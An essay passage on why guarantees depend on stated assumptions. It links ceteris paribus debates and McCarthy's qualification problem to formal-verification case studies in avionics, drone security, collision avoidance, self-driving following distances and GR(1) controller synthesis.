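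Cartwright also holds that capacities are open-ended, so knowing what a part can do does not tell us what will happen. She describes a device, designed by Towfic Shomar, in which two electrons end up closer together even though the law of repulsion holds throughout. One electron stays locked in a cylinder while the repulsion drives the other out into a magnetic field. The field bends the second electron's path into a chamber attached to the cylinder, nearer to the first electron than where it started.

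Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, reject this view for fundamental physics, where they think typical theories state laws without exceptions. They agree that generalisations about economies or living things need conditions, and any generalisation about a tank needs them too.

### False, or true unless false

Such generalisations often carry the phrase "ceteris paribus", Latin for "other things being equal". *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos* (Lange, 1993) poses a dilemma about what the phrase adds. The law that a heated metal bar expands in proportion to the change in temperature is false without qualification, because a bar may fail to expand if someone is hammering on its ends. We could add that nobody is hammering, but a rigid casing would also stop the bar expanding, and there is no obvious end to the exceptions. If we instead add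 "so long as nothing interferes", we seem to have claimed only that the bar expands unless it doesn't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* repeats Lange's example of a runner who claims she can run a four-minute mile. After each failure she adds an exception, such as "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays in March". It soon becomes clear that she has not committed herself to anything.

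Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey replied in 1995 that anyone who asserts a law with an open clause promises that every exception has an independent explanation. The interfering factor has to explain something besides the exception, and the exception can't be the only evidence for it. A hammer passes this test because it also leaves dents and makes a noise. The runner's Tuesdays fail it unless she can show that they affect something else.

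Earman and Roberts found a counterexample to Pietroski and Rey's conditions: "ceteris paribus, all spherical bodies conduct electricity". A rubber ball does not conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains some of its thermal properties. Every other exception has a similar explanation, so the claim meets the conditions even though shape has nothing to do with conducting electricity. In *Ceteris Paribus Lost* (2002), Earman, Roberts and Smith give a similar example, the claim that white substances are, ceteris paribus, safe to eat. Gerhard Schurz proved that the problem is general. The conditions require little more than that the events in question have identifiable deterministic causes.

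Their test does not require the condition to be relevant to the result. The proof about the tank is better in this respect, because one can see what each number contributes. If the threshold were 95 litres instead of 90, the level could reach almost 105 before the drain opened, and the proof would fail.

Earman and colleagues think a more serious problem is that nobody can test a law with an open clause. To predict anything from it, we must also assume that nothing is interfering. If we can state that assumption in a form we can check, we can put it into the law and delete the open clause. Otherwise, the prediction depends on something untestable. They still find such statements useful as shorthand. An oncologist who says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, can then give the statistics and laboratory results behind the remark.

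Lange defends open clauses on the grounds that scientists in a field agree on what counts as interference, even though they could never state all of it at once. They also leave out factors too rare to matter for their purposes. Economists, for example, needn't mention that an increase in supply would not lower prices if a comet destroyed all life on Earth. Earman and Roberts worry that a whole community could quietly change what it counts as interference whenever a result was unwelcome. They compare this with astrologers who claim that only qualified practitioners know when a birth date determines character. A supplier with a faulty pump would be tempted to do the same, which is one reason for Meyer's rule against hidden clauses.

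### Replacing an open clause with a list

Schurz's *Ceteris paribus laws* (2002) distinguishes comparative clauses, which require other factors to stay the same, from exclusive clauses, which require disturbing factors to be absent. Researchers can test a comparative claim without knowing what the other factors are. They divide the subjects at random, so that both groups have roughly the same mix of those factors, and change one thing in one group. Contracts mostly need exclusive clauses. The tank's owner wants to know when the level will stay below 100, and learning that it rises that high less often with a controller than without one is little help.

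Exclusive clauses can be definite or indefinite. A definite clause names what it excludes, which gives a strict statement of the form "whenever A and C hold, B holds". An indefinite clause excludes every disturbance. "Birds can fly" needs an indefinite clause, because some birds will still be unable to fly after we exclude broken wings, oily feathers and any finite number of other troubles.

A contract replaces the indefinite clause with a definite one. Where a manual might promise that the tank will not overflow "under normal conditions", the contract lists the cap on inflow, the accuracy of the readings and the behaviour of the drain. If the tank overflows while all of these hold, the promise was false, and the supplier cannot add another exception afterwards. The contract is therefore not empty, but it can be false when applied to a real tank, even though the theorem about the model remains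 true.

### McCarthy's rowboat

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to give programs common sense. McCarthy calls it the qualification problem in *Circumscription*. However many conditions a programmer writes down, someone can think of another. For example, crossing a river by rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other.

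McCarthy imagines giving an "inventive dunce" the well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The dunce raises possibilities that the puzzle doesn't rule out. He first suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

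McCarthy's remedy is a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. We state that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and then conjecture that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. Let P(x) mean that x is an obstacle, let A(P) be the known facts about obstacles, and let Φ be any other description we might put in place of P. The rule is

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

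Let P(x) mean "x is an obstacle". If the facts would still be true with Φ in place of P, and everything that satisfies Φ is an obstacle, then every obstacle satisfies Φ. For example, if the only known obstacle is a leak, we can take Φ(x) to mean "x is the leak", and it follows from the rule that nothing else is wrong with the boat.

A new fact can overturn such a conclusion. If we learn that the oars are missing, we can no longer infer that the leak is the only obstacle. In ordinary logic, by contrast, adding a premise never invalidates a proof, so the theorem about the tank still holds after we learn that someone has drilled a hole in the wall. We have to decide for ourselves whether the theorem is still useful.

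In *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem*, Ginsberg and Smith proposed attaching to each action a set of constraints that might block it, partly to reduce computation. This organises the search for obstacles, but the program can still consider only the constraints in its description of the world.

McCarthy notes that in a puzzle, by convention, nothing relevant exists beyond what the puzzle and common sense supply. Someone crossing a real river should treat that conclusion as a hypothesis. A formal proof about a tank can treat its listed conditions as complete, much like a puzzle, but the owner of a tank in a real basement can't be sure that nothing else matters.

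### A proof about a model

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat doubted the report because the system was new, tensions were not especially high and Khrushchev was in New York.

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, uses this false alarm to argue that a formal proof could not have been expected to prevent it. His reasoning is roughly as follows:

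1. To build a computer system, designers first make a simplified model of the world.
2. They write both the program and its specification in the terms of that model.
3. A proof of correctness shows that the program meets the specification.
4. The proof therefore compares two descriptions with each other, and does not show that the model fits the world.

If the designers' model left out the moon, so did their specification, and a program could have met that specification perfectly. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such results "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Simulation does not solve the problem, because it uses a model too.

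He also shows how hard it is to specify even a refrigerator. A buyer might ask a supplier for an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a power limit of 200 watts and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag might meet these requirements, and so might a refrigerator that flings projectiles when the door opens. Yet a good refrigerator would fail to meet them if the customer unplugged it or put a running toaster inside. The buyer needs more conditions on the product and more assumptions about its use.

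Smith's argument establishes what a proof is about, but it doesn't imply that every list of assumptions is equally bad. He says that trying to prove a program correct often uncovers mistakes because it forces people to make their model explicit. If the designers at Thule had written "only missiles return echoes like these", someone could have asked what else might, as van Lamsweerde did with the handbrake, though they might still have overlooked the moon.

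### Bounding a variable

Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, argues that laws in physics need not list disturbing factors, because physicists have methods for dealing with them. A contract theorist can similarly argue that if every disturbance has to act through a particular variable, it is enough to limit that variable without naming the disturbances.

Earman and colleagues apply this to the metal bar. The list of exceptions, including the hammer and the rigid casing, seems endless only if we avoid the language of physics. A single condition, that no external stresses act on the boundary of the bar, rules them all out.

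Hempel's *Provisoes* (1988) had given a more general example, which Earman and Roberts quote. To predict the motion of two bodies from their gravity alone, one must exclude electric, magnetic and frictional forces, radiation pressure and even "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences". Instead of listing every such influence, it is enough to require that the total force on each body equal the gravitational pull of the other, because the F in Newton's second law, F = ma, is the total force on a body. Any other influence that changed the motion, even a supernatural one, would have to change the total force and so would break the condition.

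This works only if the theory is right that total force and mass determine acceleration. Earman and Roberts accept that a theory may be false and may leave out some factors. Cartwright thinks that even F = ma holds only where nothing outside the theory interferes, and she sees no good empirical reason to believe that complete theories can describe the world at large.

For the tank, the theory is just that the level changes by the amount of water that enters minus the amount that leaves. If "inflow" means all the water that enters, from any source, the cap of 5 litres a minute covers a burst main, a leaking roof and a neighbour's hose. The bucket and the roof seemed earlier to need separate conditions, but this cap covers them both.

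A brick dropped into the tank raises the level without adding any water. The designer can rule this out too by limiting how fast anything may raise the level. The widest assumption of this kind is that nothing ever raises the level to 100. It covers every possible disturbance but makes the contract empty, because it is the same as the guarantee. A useful assumption has to constrain a variable far enough from the guarantee that the guarantee still needs to be proved.

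A cap on inflow also doesn't rule out a crack in the wall. If a crack at the 80-litre mark is wide enough to let out all the incoming water, the level never goes above 80, so no reading reaches 90 and the drain never opens. The inflow stays within its limit and the level stays below 100, so the contract holds, even though up to 300 litres an hour run onto the floor. The owner wanted a dry floor, and a contract for that would also have to limit the water that leaves by any route other than the drain.

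Bounding a variable therefore removes the need to list every cause that could affect it, but the designer must still work out which variables matter.

### Three senses of "checkable"

People who say that a contract makes its conditions checkable can mean at least three things:

- **Expressible:** someone can state the condition in a finite form with a definite meaning.
- **Provable from other contracts:** the guarantees of other components imply the condition, so the designer can discharge it.
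- **Observable in operation:** an instrument or a person can detect a violation while the system runs.

A condition may be checkable in one sense and not in another.

| Condition | Expressible? | Provable from other contracts? | Observable in operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe delivers at most 5 litres a minute | Yes | Yes, if the pump's contract guarantees it | Yes, with a flow meter |
| All water entering the tank is at most 5 litres a minute | Yes | Only if contracts cover every source | Partly, since a meter in the pipe misses the roof |
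| The power eventually returns after a cut | Yes | Yes, if the supplier guarantees it | No, since no finite wait refutes it |
| Nothing interferes | Only as an open clause | No | Not in general, since nobody has said what to look for |

The first two rows show a drawback of bounding a variable. Counting water from every source makes the list more complete but the condition harder to observe. Hempel's planetary example raises a similar difficulty. Earman and Roberts think his main point was that one can state the necessary condition only in the theory's own terms, such as "force", and not as positions that an astronomer could observe without the theory.

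Writing an assumption down expresses what needs to be checked but does not provide a way to check it. The designer needs a contract from someone else to discharge the assumption, and an instrument in the right place to observe whether it holds. People can also notice trouble that nobody wrote down, as they did at Thule, but only if they have time to think.

### Agents that invent new interventions

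If McCarthy's dunce moved into the building and had something to gain from flooding it, he would look for ways to do so that the designer had not considered. This would make the designer's job harder, but it is debatable whether it would also change the argument over whether the conditions can be fully listed.

The argument that the dunce only makes the conditions harder to list is that a proof covers every trace that meets the assumption, whether the water comes from rain or from a plot. If the main can deliver at most 8 litres a minute and the drain removes 9, no sequence of valve settings will overfill the tank while the drain works. An invention still has to act through physical quantities, so a limit on the right quantity covers inventions nobody has made yet, just as Hempel's condition covers devils. If the dunce does find a gap, the designer can correct the list, as astronomers did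 when they found Neptune. The gap existed before he arrived, and he is just more likely than the weather to expose it.

Rarity is one reason to leave a condition off the list. Economists can ignore comets on these grounds, and a tank designer ignores the possibility that someone will wedge the level sensor. These judgements rely on past frequencies, which are a good guide as long as the disturbances have nothing to do with the contract. But an agent that wants the guarantee to fail will look for the conditions left off the list, so a wedged sensor may be almost certain in that agent's building even if it is rare everywhere else.

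Estimating probabilities more carefully may not help much. McCarthy points out that people usually settle on the normal interpretation of a situation before they think of sea monsters, so they never assign the monsters a probability. Cartwright's open-ended capacities add to the difficulty, because familiar parts can have unexpected effects in a new arrangement. In her example, taxes normally raise prices, but in a model economy with two goods, a tax on one of them can lower prices through the same principles. An agent that can rearrange the parts can look for such effects deliberately.

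The argument that only the difficulty changes is convincing where a physical limit supports the condition, as with the larger drain, but most of the tank's other conditions have no such support. We expect the sensor to be accurate, the drain to open within a minute and the wall to stay intact because similar parts have behaved that way when nobody was trying to defeat them. That evidence is much weaker for a building with the dunce in it. The argument for those conditions therefore does change, and the designer has to find a new reason to believe them or use isolation to keep the agent away from the parts they concern.

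## Engineering projects that wrote their assumptions down

Engineers have collected failure rates for aircraft components over many years, and designers can base their assumptions about equipment on these rates. Some projects have also had to make assumptions about hackers, pilots and drivers, whose behaviour is harder to predict from past records.

### Power on board an aircraft

Nuzzo, Xu and colleagues used contracts to design an aircraft's power distribution system in *A Contract-Based Methodology for Aircraft Electric Power System Design*. Generators feed shared conductors called buses, rectifiers turn alternating current into direct current, and a controller opens and closes switches to reroute power when something fails. A typical requirement is that the chance of an essential load going without power for too long must be less than one in a billion per flight hour.

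Their main assumptions about the equipment were:

- Components fail independently of each other.
- A component that fails during a flight stays failed.
- Combinations of failures below a chosen probability do not happen.

One of their layouts has three generators and two rectifiers, each either healthy or failed, so there are 32 combinations. The last assumption rules out the 11 in which all the generators or both rectifiers have failed, and the controller has to keep every bus powered in the other 21.

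Each rectifier has a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing during a mission. If failures are independent, both fail with a probability of 4 in 100 million, which accounts for almost all the risk in this layout. If overheating could also disable both at once, with a probability of one in a million, the risk would be about 26 times higher. The most redundant layout has a calculated failure probability of 2.6 in a million billion, and a shared cause with a probability of one in a billion would make failure nearly 400,000 times more likely. At that level, the figure depends far more on the independence assumption than on the quality of the parts. Aircraft designers put groups of components in physically separate panels, which helps against a fire but not against a manufacturing fault common to both rectifiers.

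The team proved that a controller that meets its contract exists if the wiring layout meets its own contract and the controller has enough time to operate the switches. Engineers can therefore design the two separately. Nuzzo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues note in *A Platform-Based Design Methodology with Contracts and Related Tools* that people did these proofs by hand. A synthesis tool then constructed a controller with 32 states in 1.6 seconds.

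The team also tried splitting the work between two controllers, one for alternating current (AC) and one for direct current (DC). The DC controller's task was impossible as first stated, because a rectifier without power can't supply a bus. So the AC controller had to guarantee that both of its buses would always have power, a dependence that a single central controller would have hidden.

The synthesis tool had treated the switches as instantaneous, so the team checked the timing in a more detailed simulation. The voltage on an essential bus may be out of range for at most 70 milliseconds. In the worst case, two generators and then a rectifier fail, each just before the voltage has recovered from the previous failure. When the controller and the switches each took 20 milliseconds to respond, the voltage stayed out of range 24.4 milliseconds longer than allowed. To meet the limit with the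 same switches, the controller would have to respond within 6.5 milliseconds. The logic was correct in both cases, and the violation came only from the timing assumption.

Other studies have used contracts at a similarly early stage of design. In *Methodology and Tools for Next Generation Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Nuzzo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Murray, a program went through 1,251 configurations of an aircraft air-conditioning and pressurisation system in 6.5 minutes. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Rouquette, Pinto and Incer, 2024; published in a journal in 2026) applies the Pacti tool to a spacecraft rendezvous and an aircraft's thermal management system. These projects show that the methods can handle realistic design problems, and the power study found an unsafe design before anyone built it. They provide no flight records to show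 whether real failures are as independent as the models assume.

### Requirements for a flight control system

AGREE is a tool that checks whether the contracts of a system's parts imply the contract of the whole. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) applies it to a NASA design in which four computers send commands to the same control surfaces. If one computer's command fails, the system sets it to zero and the other three increase theirs by a third to compensate.

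The designers assumed that all the components run on the same clock, which they considered reasonable for this system. Another assumption limited the range of the sensor signals reaching the part that calculates the commands. AGREE avoids the circular reasoning that Abadi and Lamport warned about by putting the components in a fixed order, so that two components cannot justify each other's assumptions at the same instant. A component may still rely on what any of the others did one step earlier.

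The team wrote 32 guarantees for five kinds of component. On a laptop, AGREE took 7 seconds to prove the top-level contract from the contracts of the four computers, and 115 seconds to prove one computer's contract from those of its parts. Much of the human effort went into turning English sentences into formulas, which exposed some mistakes before AGREE had proved anything. For example, one requirement specified how to combine four sensor readings when their spread was less than or greater than a tolerance. It didn't cover a spread exactly equal to the tolerance, so the result in that case could have been any number.

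AGREE found a less obvious conflict. One requirement set a computer's output multiplier to 0 if its command had failed, and another set it to 1 if a data link had failed. Both failures can happen at once. Both the engineers who wrote the requirements and the people who turned them into formulas had missed this. The solution was to decide which rule took priority.

In another case, the requirement was to use a backup value when two sensors disagreed, but the implementation sometimes averaged the backup with the sensor that agreed with it. The experts decided that the implementation was right and amended the requirement, as they often did in this project. A failed proof shows that two descriptions disagree, and someone still has to decide which one to correct.

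Some requirements also became weaker when the team formalised them. One originally required the aircraft to remain reasonably easy to fly after any single failure, as measured on a scale pilots use to rate handling. AGREE can't prove anything about a pilot's opinion, so the team proved that the average of the four signals sent to each actuator stays within fixed limits. Signals outside those limits might make the aircraft hard to control, but it could still be hard to fly with signals inside them.

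### Drones under attack

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to develop vehicles that could withstand hackers. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues applied AGREE and several other methods to a small quadcopter and to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

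The project began with two assumptions about users and attackers. The first was that every command from an authorised user is legitimate, even if it would crash the aircraft, since a military operator might have a reason to do that. The second was that attackers can always jam the radio. The aircraft therefore has to reject unauthorised commands at all times, but has to carry out authorised ones promptly only if nobody is jamming the radio. If the radio link fails, the aircraft switches to a behaviour chosen in advance.

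The designers had a plan for jamming, but no straightforward protection against an attacker who stole an authorised user's identity. The software would obey the attacker and still meet its specification. By writing down the assumption that this wouldn't happen, they at least made it clear that somebody else has to protect the operators' credentials.

On the helicopter, AGREE was used to check, among other things, the rules for sharing control among several ground stations. A station that may only operate the camera, for instance, must not be able to change the flight path. The proof assumed that the smallest software components met their contracts, and other tools or tests had to show that the code did so. The programme also used a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that it isolates programs from each other.

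The helicopter's flight computer still ran a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. The team accepted this because the flight computer could communicate with the outside world only through the mission computer, which ran seL4. Having only one route to the flight computer made it much easier to believe the assumption that no attacker could reach it.

A team of professional penetration testers attacked the vehicles before and after the changes. They compromised the original quadcopter in several ways and the original helicopter within an hour. For the later tests, they had the design documents and source code and could launch attacks from less critical components on board. They found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts. In flight tests, neither an infected USB device nor compromised camera software disrupted the helicopter.

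This is stronger evidence than a proof about a model, because skilled people were looking for something the designers had missed. But the programme changed the architecture, programming language, operating system and build process together, so it's impossible to tell from the results how much the contracts contributed. The programme also didn't give a second team the same budget to secure the aircraft by conventional means.

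### From research to military products

DARPA followed HACMS with a programme called CASE. Its goals included automatically changing a system's design to counter threats and putting older software in virtual machines to isolate it from the rest of the system (Cofer, 2022, *CASE overview Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*). According to Trustworthy Systems, a research group that works on seL4, the current programme, PROVERS, is meant to produce tools for defence engineers who are not experts in formal methods.

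DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (June 2025) announced that the US Air Force would use tools based on formal methods on the MQ-9 Reaper drone. Cofer's *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (September 2025) reported that Collins Aerospace had run its software for multi-drone missions on seL4 without changes, and that the software had completed a simulated surveillance mission. Two of its applications had to run elsewhere in the simulation because they did not fit on a single processor core, and support for several cores was unfinished. A demonstration of the programme's analysis tools was still to come. The Collins result therefore concerns isolation and does not yet show that contracts for the mission software hold.

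Companies have published few figures on cost. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a survey of formal verification, reports that the aircraft maker Dassault saves about a person-month on each release of its flight software. It also reports that automated analysis and test generation at Collins can save hundreds of person-days on large avionics systems. These savings come from formal methods in general, so a company that only added contracts might save much less.

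### Another aircraft in the way

The US Federal Aviation Administration has developed ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for large aircraft. If another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot, for example, to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It chooses this advice using a large table of scores calculated in advance.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out the positions and speeds from which each piece of advice is safe. They used a hybrid model, which combines continuous motion with discrete events such as a new instruction, and checked the proofs with a theorem prover. Their basic model assumes that the two aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal speed, the intruder does not change its vertical speed, and the pilot follows the advice with at least a specified vertical acceleration.

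A simple calculation shows how such a proof depends on these assumptions. Two aircraft are dangerously close if they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose both are flying level at the same altitude, and the pilot receives the instruction to climb:

1. The pilot takes 5 seconds to respond.
2. The aircraft then accelerates upwards at a quarter of the strength of gravity. It takes about 3 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and gains 39 feet in that time.
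3. It takes another 2.4 seconds or so to gain the other 61 feet.

The advice works if the aircraft are still more than 500 feet apart horizontally after about 10.6 seconds. But if the intruder starts the same climb at the same moment, the advice fails however early it comes, because their vertical separation never increases.

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) compares its safe regions with the advice from a version of the real system, ACAS X. In some cases, ACAS X gave advice that the paper's theorem did not class as safe. The aircraft would not necessarily collide in these cases, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. Each case gives the developers a specific situation to examine without waiting for a near miss.

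The assumption about the intruder is the weak point, because an intruder with its own collision-avoidance system may also receive advice, and so is especially likely to manoeuvre in the encounters the theorem covers. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) criticises earlier analyses for severely restricting the intruder's manoeuvres. It models the encounter as a game in which both aircraft make their own decisions, and proves conditions under which the pilot always has some way to avoid a collision. The intruder no longer has to fly predictably, but the result still depends on limits to how fast it can manoeuvre, and it doesn't show that ACAS X will recommend a safe manoeuvre when one exists.

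### A safe distance between cars

Cars travel much closer together than aircraft, and most drivers have no system for coordinating with other cars. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules cover situations such as following another car, merging, yielding right of way and driving where visibility is poor. An automated car that obeys them should never cause a collision, although another driver may still hit it.

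For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or more, and the front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last term is the shortest distance in which the front car is assumed to stop.

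Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. The automated car behind responds within 1 second, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² before it responds, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. Its developer assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s². The calculation is:

- During the response time, the automated car travels up to 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second.
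- Braking takes up to another 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres.
- The car in front travels at least 20² / 16 = 25 metres before it stops.

The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, or 2.8 seconds at that speed.

If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 20 metres and the gap is 5 metres too short in the worst case. This could happen, since a car that stops from 100 kilometres per hour in 40 metres averages 9.6 m/s². The developer could raise the assumed limit to 10 m/s² and leave a gap of 61.5 metres. The calculation also depends on the automated car's own brakes and on the road. If the surface is so slippery that the automated car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 121 metres to brake instead of 60.5.

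### Assumptions about other drivers

RSS gives the formula but leaves the developer to choose the numbers. The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, asks developers to consider a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do. It goes through situations such as following a car, driving alongside one, meeting oncoming traffic and approaching a pedestrian. Depending on the situation, the assumptions concern:

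- the longest time another road user takes to respond;
- their highest speed, both along the road and sideways;
- their greatest acceleration in each direction;
- the hardest they will brake, which matters if they are in front;
- the least they will brake once they respond, which matters if they are behind or oncoming;
- how quickly they can stop moving sideways;
- how far they may drift from a straight path, and how sharply they may turn.

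The standard does not set numerical limits for these quantities, so two companies can both follow it and make quite different promises. Anyone who knows the companies' numbers can still compare those promises. A regulator could also ask how often real drivers exceed each limit.

Road engineers have measured some of these quantities to work out how far ahead a driver must be able to see in order to stop. In the studies behind the Green Book, the road-design manual of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials, about 90% of drivers braked harder than 3.4 m/s² when they had to stop for something unexpected in the road, and most braked harder than 4.5 m/s². A response time of 2.5 seconds is long enough for at least 90% of drivers. If a developer assumes that other drivers will brake at 4 m/s² or more in an emergency, then by the braking figures, between a tenth and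 a half of drivers would not do so.

These results show that a limit can sound cautious and still exclude many ordinary people. They don't measure how often people break a limit in everyday traffic. Some of the drivers could perhaps have braked harder if they had needed to, and many newer cars can brake automatically.

### How an automated car affects the drivers around it

The way an automated car drives can push other drivers beyond the assumed limits. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s with a human driver 20 metres behind it at the same speed, and the human takes 1.5 seconds to respond. If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres. The human has 45 metres to stop and uses 30 of them before braking, so the human's car would have to brake at more than 13 m/s², which ordinary tyres can't do even on a dry road. The driver may swerve instead, and break the limit on sideways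 movement that someone in the next lane is relying on.

If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², the human needs to brake at just over 5 m/s². The human's car can brake that hard, but by the Green Book's figures at least a tenth of drivers would not. Under RSS, the resulting collision would be the fault of the human, who was following too closely, even though it would affect the people in both cars.

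The developer can reduce this risk by adding a condition on the automated car's behaviour, as in the first repair to the tank. With a gap of 56.5 metres ahead, the car can brake at 4 m/s² and still avoid the car in front when that car brakes at 8 m/s². With a smaller gap, it may have to brake much harder, leaving the driver behind it too little room to stop. RSS already requires a car that changes lanes to leave a safe distance for the car behind it, but it cannot prevent the driver of that car from closing the distance afterwards.

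A large gap also gives other drivers room to cut in. If someone pulls in 20 metres ahead at the same speed, the automated car is 36.5 metres short of its safe distance and has to slow down, which may open another gap. Human drivers often leave less room than this car does, so a developer who estimated the frequency of cut-ins from human traffic could easily underestimate how often they will happen to this car.

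## Faulty assumptions found in specifications, verified software and accidents

A developer who underestimates how often other drivers cut in has at least written an assumption down, and can correct the number later. Assumptions also fail in less convenient ways. The documented cases fall into four groups:

- Unstated: the guarantee depended on a condition that nobody had written down.
- Stated but false: somebody wrote the condition down, and it didn't hold.
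- Lost in reuse: the condition held where people first used the component, and nobody checked it when they moved the component somewhere else.
- Falsified by the system: the component's own behaviour made the condition false.

The evidence comes from three kinds of sources, which support different conclusions. A program can check every specification in a collection and give the rate of faulty assumptions in that collection. A bug hunt in verified software shows where the faults were, but not how many remain. An accident report explains one failure in detail, but leaves out systems with equally bad assumptions that never crashed.

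### A forklift that broke its own fork

*On the Software Engineering Challenges of Applying Reactive Synthesis to Robotics* (Maoz and Ringert, 2018) describes a Lego forklift from the authors' laboratory at Tel Aviv University. The forklift carries cargo between stations, and a synthesis tool constructs its controller from a specification. One early controller sent a lift command when the fork was already up, and the robot destroyed its lifting mechanism.

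The controller had met its specification. Anyone writing ordinary code for the motor would have known not to lift twice, but the researchers forgot to specify this, and the tool worked only from the specification. They later added a variable that records whether the fork is loaded, and a guarantee that the robot never lifts when loaded or drops when empty.

The forklift's second problem came from two explicit assumptions. One was that the station sensor's reading does not change while the robot stands still, and the other was that the robot finds a station infinitely often. Under the first assumption, a robot that stops between stations and never moves again will never find another station. This makes the second assumption false, so the specification no longer requires the robot to deliver anything. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) reports that the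 real robot did sometimes stop and stay put. To find out why, Maoz and Ringert had the tool label each step of the controller with the reason it was included.

Maoz and Ringert think this kind of fault may be worse than an unrealizable specification. The tool reports immediately when no controller exists, but engineers discover that a controller wins by falsifying an assumption only during testing or after delivery.

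### How common the problem is

After the forklift case, Maoz and Ringert built a tool that looks for such faults automatically. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016), they ran it on 79 specifications and concluded that non-well-separation, which lets a controller force its environment to break the assumptions, was a common problem. The tool also finds a minimal set of assumptions responsible for the fault. For the forklift, that would be the two assumptions about the station, since neither causes harm alone.

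It is hard to estimate how common faulty assumptions are in engineering practice, because the collections of specifications that researchers use are small and lopsided. *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (Firman, Maoz and Ringert, 2017) describes 78 specifications that students wrote for Lego robots, of which 17 are unrealizable. But the set includes successive revisions of the same few robots, and some teams saved far more revisions than others. A humanoid robot accounts for 21 of the specifications and 8 of the unrealizable ones, while a self-parking car accounts for only 4 specifications. Leaving out the humanoid lowers the unrealizable share from 22% to 16%. Another 40 specifications in the same study describe just two systems at different sizes, and engineers wrote none of the 118 specifications in the two groups.

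Specifications can also contain redundant elements. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found many that could be deleted without changing what the specification means. A redundant assumption can still slow synthesis, and a reviewer may believe it protects against something.

One remedy is to change the controller rather than the assumptions. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, synthesize "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from meeting an assumption. They also give quick methods for detecting the fault, and report that both worked well on benchmarks from earlier research. A kind forklift would not park between stations to avoid having to meet its guarantees. It could still break its fork, because kindness covers only the assumptions in the specification,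 and the fork's limit wasn't one of them.

### A semester of writing specifications

For *Using Reactive Synthesis* (2023), Ma’ayan and Maoz followed 20 computer science students through a 13-week course. More than half of the students already worked as software engineers. The researchers taught them what the specification language meant, but deliberately did not teach them how synthesis works. Working in pairs, the students wrote specifications for a patrolling robot, a vacuum cleaner and the traffic lights at a junction, then ran the resulting controllers in simulation. By the end, the pairs had saved 599 versions of 88 specifications.

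Twelve percent of the specifications were unrealizable. Students probably ran into the problem more often than that, since a team could fix a specification before saving it, and about a tenth of all discussion in the course concerned unrealizability.

One team's work on the junction shows how assumptions get into a specification. The tool reported that the controller could not guarantee that cars would ever drive if the fog never lifted, so the team assumed that there would always eventually be a moment without fog. The tool then raised the same objection about road works, and the team assumed that there would always eventually be a moment without road works. The specification was still unrealizable, because fog and road works could take turns. In temporal logic, the team had assumed

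GF ¬fog ∧ GF ¬works

and this is weaker than GF (¬fog ∧ ¬works), which requires moments when both are absent. The team added each assumption because the tool needed it to find a controller. Nobody had consulted a weather record.

Six of the ten teams reported specifications that were not well-separated. They had this problem less often than unrealizability, but in many cases they noticed it only after watching the controller run for some time. One team found that its controller met none of its guarantees.

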